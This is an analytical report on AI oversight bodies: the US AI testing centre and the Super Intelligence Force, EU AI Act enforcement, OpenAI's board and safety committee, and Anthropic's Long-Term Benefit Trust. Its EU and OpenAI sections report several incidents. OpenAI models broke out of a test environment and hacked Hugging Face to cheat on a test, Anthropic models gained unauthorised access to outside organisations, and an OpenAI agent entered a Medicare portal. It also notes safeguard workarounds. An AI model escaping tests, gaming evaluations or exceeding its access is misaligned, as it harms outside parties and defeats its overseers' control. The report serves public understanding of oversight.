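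In October the White House moved to take closer charge of the centre, which by then had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Three of its senior officials were to move to the White House and report to Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, quoted an official who said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

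### Whether the renaming weakened oversight

The administration argues that the old institute gave too much weight to restriction, and that CAISI can check security without slowing innovation. It can point to the new company agreements and to evaluations that continued after the renaming. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) supports part of this claim. Its audit, which ran to 27 August 2026, found that several published evaluations showed a working testing function rather than a single report, but it found no public record of agencies using the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

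Critics give more weight to independence. Transformer argued that America's system for vetting models has little influence over what happens to them, and contrasted CAISI with Britain's institute, which is central to its government's oversight of advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI. People who spoke to ABC News worried that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

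The renaming seems to have done little damage. The budget stayed the same, testing continued, and the centre gained agreements with three more companies. Oversight weakened mainly in the spring and summer of 2026, when the White House removed a director and restricted publication. By then the government was taking the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. That made the centre's work more valuable to the White House, which gave officials a stronger reason to control it.

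Closer control could also make the centre more effective. ABC News noted that some people expect it to gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being nearer to the president. A technical team that can take a worrying result directly to officials who can act on it may have more authority in practice than one that publishes reports nobody acts on. But outsiders will find it very hard to check what the testers found or whether politics changed the outcome.

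### What a law would protect

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current level. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

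A committee vote is an early step, and the bill would still have to pass both the House and the Senate. Authorising a sum only permits the spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately each year. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader package that would combine the bill with safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws, and the bill's prospects may depend on the debate over that package. Someone who wants strong oversight could support the centre and still reject the package, since states might lose more power over AI companies than the centre gained.

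A statute would have stopped a new administration from abolishing the centre by order, but it would not necessarily have kept Burns in his job or the reports public. To do that, Congress would also need to limit the reasons for removing a director and require the centre to publish its findings, except for dangerous details.

Congress required the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and exempted it from the usual two-year expiry, but the statute did not ensure a prompt start. The commerce secretary appoints the members, and the first ones took their seats in April 2022, more than a year after the act became law.

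It is unclear whether the committee still has members or meets, so it is too early to judge how well the statute has protected it. A secretary can leave seats empty, and officials can choose not to call meetings. The US privacy oversight board, which Congress also created, has had such vacancies. A statute would have made the Homeland Security board harder to close outright, but the board might still have been left without members or meetings.

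### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the newest federal AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, days after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. The force is based on the president's decision rather than an act of Congress.

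Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael help lead it. The members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Consulting these groups would not make them members, and the US law on advisory committees does not cover groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the Force probably does not have to open its meetings to the public.

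The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, eleven days after the announcement, and adopted a charter. This began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The members also agreed to commission the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

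Much of the Force's other work concerns a voluntary accord that AI company leaders signed with Trump in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on it. Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the companies set up a body to regulate themselves.

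The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. But the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, as Stan noted, and a month after the announcement the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies followed the accord. Companies therefore cannot tell from the warning what would happen if they reported an incident late.

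Pressure is more likely to come from the members' own departments. According to the Wilson Center, in June 2026, before the Force existed, the administration temporarily used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable system after the company's partners found ways round its safeguards. The government already had the powers it used. A group that includes the treasury secretary and a senior defence official could coordinate such powers, and might therefore have considerable authority in practice, even with no formal powers. The same officials want American companies to stay ahead of China, which gives them a reason to use those powers sparingly.

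So far the Force has produced a charter, a warning and a request for a report. The Wilson Center's audit of the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations similarly found that the administration had made the most progress on those a department could meet by issuing a document. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and Trump can decide without Congress whether it continues after that.

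## The authorities that enforce the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives its enforcers a basis in law that the American bodies lacked. Only a new law, agreed by the European Parliament and the governments of the member states, could remove their powers. The Act is therefore a good test of whether legal powers are enough to make oversight work. The authorities have begun to use those powers on leading AI companies. But many governments were late to appoint their national authorities, and legislators postponed some of the Act's main rules before they applied.

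### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has sole authority over general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build products on. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also supervises some finished products, namely AI systems from the same company as the underlying model and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

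National authorities enforce the rules for most other uses. For example, the AI Office oversees a chatbot that OpenAI runs on its own model, but a national authority oversees a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on the same model. National authorities check systems already on the market, and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A country may have a separate authority check AI in banks or law enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

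Three other bodies advise the enforcers. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it. The Advisory Forum includes companies and civil society groups.

The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, so the Commission decides whether to fine or restrict a company. The Commission also worries about Europe's competitiveness and its relations with Washington, and the office's own tasks include promoting AI innovation as well as policing it. The Commission therefore has reasons to hesitate before penalizing a company that a separate agency might not have.

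### Powers over model providers

Companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year, but it received information from companies and held what it called technical compliance dialogues about how they assessed and reduced risks. Most companies with the most advanced models had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, although Meta had not.

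The EU AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as a sequence. The office can first require a company to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel has issued an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The company must then give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code.

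If the evaluation reveals a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, much as it does in competition cases.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion.

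On paper, these powers go far beyond the voluntary access that the American and Australian testers have, because a company that refused the AI Office would be breaking the law. But not every model is fully covered yet, because companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

### The missing national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities. At least 12 of the 27 missed the deadline, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Competent Authority Crisis*, which named France, Germany and Ireland among the countries without the necessary legislation.

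Later counts are less reliable. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that uses an AI model to write its articles, checked a Commission web page in April 2026 and found no designated authority for 19 member states. FoxxeLabs also reports 19, but it counts countries that had not named a "single point of contact", the office that coordinates with the Commission and answers the public. A country can have an authority without a contact point, so 19 may overstate how many countries lack an authority. The Commission's page may also have been missing recent appointments.

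There seems to be no reliable public count for late 2026. In August, the Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depended on them designating authorities properly and giving those authorities enough resources. At a November meeting, member states compared their experience with market surveillance and the Act's prohibited practices, so at least some national authorities were working by then.

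The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as systems that exploit vulnerable people in harmful ways. In a country with no authority to enforce the Act, a person harmed by such a system may have no regulator to complain to, unless the AI Office supervises that system.

The AI Act requires governments to set up these authorities by a deadline, but the Commission decides whether to pursue a government that misses it. The Commission can start infringement proceedings, which can eventually reach the EU's court. According to The Machine Herald, the Commission had announced no such proceedings over the missing authorities by April 2026.

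### How many people enforce the rules

In the summer of 2026 several publications reported that 36 people would enforce the AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that this figure covers only the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an article on a Czech technology site, wrongly treated it as the whole European enforcement team.

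The Commission's figures are somewhat higher. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures of 36 and "over 40" appear to describe the same unit, and may differ because the unit hired more people or because the sources counted differently. Neither figure includes the staff of national authorities.

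The office has grown considerably. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked specifically on the Act (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, called it "massively understaffed". In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 more people, mainly for centralised enforcement (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). When enforcement began, Fortune (2026) put the expansion at 38 people, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 40 new contract posts in two units. These may well be the same posts, so adding the figures together could count them twice.

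Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, up from 36, according to AI Founders. Christoph explains that a report by the think tank Pour Demain set the same target for staff supervising general-purpose models. The request is therefore for more than four times as many people supervising those models. An AI Office with 160 staff in total would fall well short of that, and the office is already close to that size.

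Hiring enough people may be difficult even with the money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two AI Office staff had left in 2025 for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no legal powers. The institute started with more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million in funding, and the government had freed it from much of the civil service bureaucracy.

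AI Founders expects such a small team to respond mainly to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That seems likely for the most technical work. A few dozen people could question several laboratories at once, but thoroughly evaluating one frontier model could occupy many of them, and companies release new models every few months. Requests for documents take much less work, so the office can send them to more companies.

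### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

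Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, including how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. The office also asked these developers how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after its release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright after failing to publish the required summary of their training data or to answer informal copyright questions.

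Two incidents that summer gave the office a more urgent issue to deal with. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

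Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is a modest sign of authority, because the office could legally demand the information, while an advisory body could only have complained that the documents were thin.

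The Commission later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to a Rapporteur report described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the questions led either company to change anything. By late November the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, a restriction or a fine under its new powers over models. The sixth test is the effect on an unwilling company. The AI Office has made companies answer questions but has not visibly made them change a model.

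### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act generally exempts research and testing that a company does before releasing a model, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted by Constantin think this puts the cases outside the AI Office's authority. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* article that likewise described the Hugging Face hack as an unclear area for enforcement.

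There are also reasons to think the AI Act covers the hack. The Commission lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, and it would be odd if that duty did not apply at the stage when such a loss of control occurred. An exemption for research also makes most sense while the research stays in the laboratory, and Hugging Face was a working business with no part in the test. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, which suggests that the company thought the law might be relevant.

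Nobody has settled the question, and the Commission can collect much information before it has to. The question would matter much more if the Commission tried to impose a fine, because a company could challenge the decision in court. If the lawyers are right, the office would have its strongest powers over models on sale and much weaker ones over unreleased models, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. Australia's planned regulator faces a similar problem, since the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was also an internal model.

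### The advisory bodies

The Commission did not appoint the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum until 1 June 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force and two months before the enforcement powers took effect.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and self-improving AI systems. Its members can help the AI Office with the technical work for which it is short of staff.

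The Advisory Forum has moved more slowly. At its second meeting, on 16 November, it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members were still discussing whether to work on AI companions or AI agents.

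The forum started too late to advise on the code of practice for model providers and much of the early guidance, which the AI Office had already produced. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (April 2026), civil society groups argued that without the forum, many discussions were left to the AI Office and the AI Board. Taking part then required contacts and a presence in Brussels, which groups working with the people most affected by AI often lack.

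The AI Board has been active for longer and held its tenth meeting on 18 November. It agreed that members would elect a chair for a two-year term.

### The postponed rules

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the amendments that postponed parts of the Act. They mainly concern high-risk AI, which includes systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

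The rules for the first group were due to apply in August 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), they will now apply 16 months later, from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, for example, the Act will not require any organisation to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights.

The omnibus amendments left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule and extended its supervision to AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The amendments reduced the immediate work of national authorities, many of which were not ready, but added to the work of the AI Office, which was already short of staff.

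Some changes weakened the law, but from 2 December 2026 the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. During the negotiations, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in its *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) that the legislators' proposals would seriously weaken the oversight powers of fundamental rights bodies. These bodies monitor some of the most sensitive systems, including those the police use.

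### Slow start or deliberate delay

New regulators usually start slowly, and the AI Office compares well with the closest precedent. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, which began requiring large platforms to manage their risks in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though its officials had years of experience in competition law and more colleagues than those at the AI Office. Four months without a fine from the AI Office is therefore not unusual. It may also be worth waiting for a careful first case, because a defeat in court would weaken every later request the Commission makes.

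Those who argue that delay serves opponents of the rules can point to July 2025, when nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies requested a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission declined to offer a general pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission proposed the omnibus four months later.

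The official, more practical reason was that companies needed technical standards explaining how to comply, and these were late. But EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) blamed industry for the late standards and described the proposed delay as part of a wider push for deregulation. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) found that member states, as well as companies, were demanding weaker rules in the name of "simplification".

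Ordinary start-up problems can explain most of the AI Office's delays. They explain less well why some governments had a year to name an authority and did not, and they do not explain why legislators postponed the rules. Some of the governments that had missed their deadline also took part in the decision to postpone, which meant they faced few consequences for being late. This does not prove that they were late on purpose.

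However, the rules for general-purpose models survived, and the Commission began to enforce them on time. This is some evidence for the value of a statute, because opponents had to seek amendments in public and won only some of them.

Campaigners are no longer the only ones dissatisfied with enforcement. In the autumn of 2026 Voss, an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November several think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to move beyond requesting information and use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

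The high-risk rules are due to apply in December 2027. If the standards or the national authorities are not ready by then, companies will have the same practical argument for postponing the rules again.

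## OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike the EU's AI Office, which has legal power over AI companies from outside, OpenAI's and Anthropic's oversight bodies have legal power within the company. Each has a public mission and the right to choose and remove directors. Management could ignore Google's external council or Axon's ethics board, but a company cannot lawfully ignore the people who appoint its board. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive in November 2023, but he was reinstated within five days.

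### The nonprofit in charge of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. But being a nonprofit made it hard to raise capital or pay employees in shares, as Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment but capped investors' returns.

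OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors, and most of them held no shares in the company. They could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Sam Altman was the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI.

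On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board held out, and on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

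On Monday employees published a letter telling the board to resign and warning that they might otherwise follow Altman to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the precise dynamics of the episode remain contested three years later.

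### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

The board had acted within its legal powers, and no court or shareholder vote overruled it. It lost because the people and resources OpenAI depended on could go elsewhere. Researchers could resign. Microsoft supplied the computing power and much of the money, and it already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Once Microsoft offered to hire everyone, the staff could expect to continue much the same work under the same leader. They also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because it threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

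A board that puts its mission first might let the company collapse rather than see it run badly, but that threat is effective only if the collapse would end the company's work. OpenAI's work would have moved to Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders, and the nonprofit would have lost its say over it.

Aghion and Tirole's model of authority describes another weakness, that people with the right to decide often know too little to use it. OpenAI's board had this problem too. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Better information might have given the directors a stronger case for dismissing Altman, but would not have stopped anyone from leaving.

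The board also handled the dismissal badly. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and never told the staff what Altman was supposed to have done. Some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had seen evidence, so part of the defeat was probably avoidable. It seems less likely that any explanation would have persuaded Microsoft to continue as before while the researchers it depended on were leaving.

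### The case for bringing Altman back

The main evidence in Altman's favour is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. It also found that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it, and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

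On this view, Altman's return corrected a poor personnel decision and saved the company from a collapse that would have left the nonprofit with little to govern. The nonprofit also kept its legal control.

This defence has two problems. First, the new board oversaw the review and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. Second, part-time directors learn most of what they know about a company from its chief executive, so they cannot oversee him if they don't believe him, even when the immediate dispute has nothing to do with safety. The review is good evidence against the popular story that the board had discovered a dangerous model, but much weaker evidence that the directors were wrong to worry about what Altman told them.

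### Superalignment and other teams OpenAI closed

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with another researcher, Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

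Superalignment was a research team with no authority to stop a product. But OpenAI's promise to give it computing power resembles the budgets that governments announce for oversight bodies, so the third test of operation applies here too. OpenAI had not published a schedule or accounts that would have let outsiders check whether the team was getting its share, and the public found out only after people had left.

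In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more capable AI. It broke up a small group called Mission Alignment in February 2026. Closing a team removes a group whose leader could object on behalf of all its members. The team's work may continue, however, and a company can reasonably decide that safety researchers are more useful alongside the people building the models.

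### The Safety and Security Committee

Soon after the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of its first members, and Roth, in *OpenAI has a new safety team*, questioned how much safety a committee run by the chief executive and fellow directors would provide. Altman left the committee that September. According to OpenAI (2025), by February 2025 the committee oversaw major model releases and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved.

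The committee's powers became firmer when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little control over the business.

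The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the nonprofit in control of the new company, with the power to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Bartlett told Route Fifty that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

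When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had fought the restructuring, regards this as the most important concession. Its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. The rule may be difficult to apply because choosing a release date is both a safety decision and a commercial one, so someone has to decide whether the rule applies.

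The foundation's lack of independence is a bigger problem. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so replacing the company's directors would often mean voting against themselves. Aprill thought people in that position would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To limit the overlap, Delaware required that within a year at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

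The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly see, plus any other safety information they get, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. This gives the committee far better access than Axon's board or Google's council had.

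In September 2026, about a month before Delaware's deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano once ran a research team at OpenAI, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust before joining the US government's AI testing institute. Few people have the expertise for these positions, as his career illustrates.

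In ordinary cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in to change that decision, which is harder than withholding an approval the company needs.

The committee's power to halt releases would also have done little about OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026. The models that hacked Hugging Face were being tested, and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was internal. The committee's broader power over safety procedures is more relevant here, since it could use that power to demand tighter controls on unreleased models.

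### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, so they had no part in its 2023 crisis. They made their company a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic argued that this was not enough. Directors of such a corporation may weigh the public interest against profit, but they are accountable only to shareholders. In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

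Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing and lets the trustees elect directors. At first they could elect only a few, with the number set to grow over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can now elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Meta's Oversight Board also uses a trust, but for funding rather than control of the company.

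Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reports that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and that trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

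Descriptions of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, says that the trust can block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts may be compatible. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes that this gives the trust time to act through its directors.

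If Anthropic were about to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could advise against it and speak to the directors they had elected. If those directors disagreed, the trustees could replace them. These steps take time, and Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a release. OpenAI's committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

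### Empty seats

The trust was slow to use its right to elect a majority. Its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined next. The trust's directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

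Kreps resigned in May, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Two of the shareholders' directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. For more than four months, the trust had a right to a majority but its directors could not outvote the others. The trustees could have solved this by filling the seat, and they have not publicly explained the delay.

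The trust also had vacancies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, gave up his seat in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). A trustee who might want a job from management has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a waiting period between the two roles would weaken that incentive. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee.

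In late October four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. At least three of them are eminent enough not to need Anthropic's approval. But none is mainly an AI safety researcher, although the filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. OpenAI's committee is stronger in AI safety expertise, with Kolter and Christiano among its members.

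### The founders' vote

The filing also created a single share, called Class F, that belongs to a company owned by the seven founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders decide by majority how to vote the share. If they have no majority, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

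Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Anthropic founders' share of the vote, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. This arrangement ends once there have been fewer than three founders at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

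Investors who buy ordinary shares get almost no control. They could not vote out Anthropic's directors for refusing to release a profitable model that the board thought dangerous. But the same arrangement gives lasting power to founders who also run the company, and the trust is supposed to hold them to account.

Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put an executive, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee, by contrast, consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust elected.

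### Who can change the trust

The trust has no expiry date, but Anthropic's original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a page on the partly automated reference site Longterm Wiki, records one threshold of 75 per cent of certain shares before November 2025, and an alternative route that involved the founders and preferred shareholders.

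According to Mowshowitz, the structure in the October filing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, which pays nothing and carries votes only on certain matters. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. Both descriptions can be true, since it would be hard to get thousands of employees to support a change unless most already wanted it.

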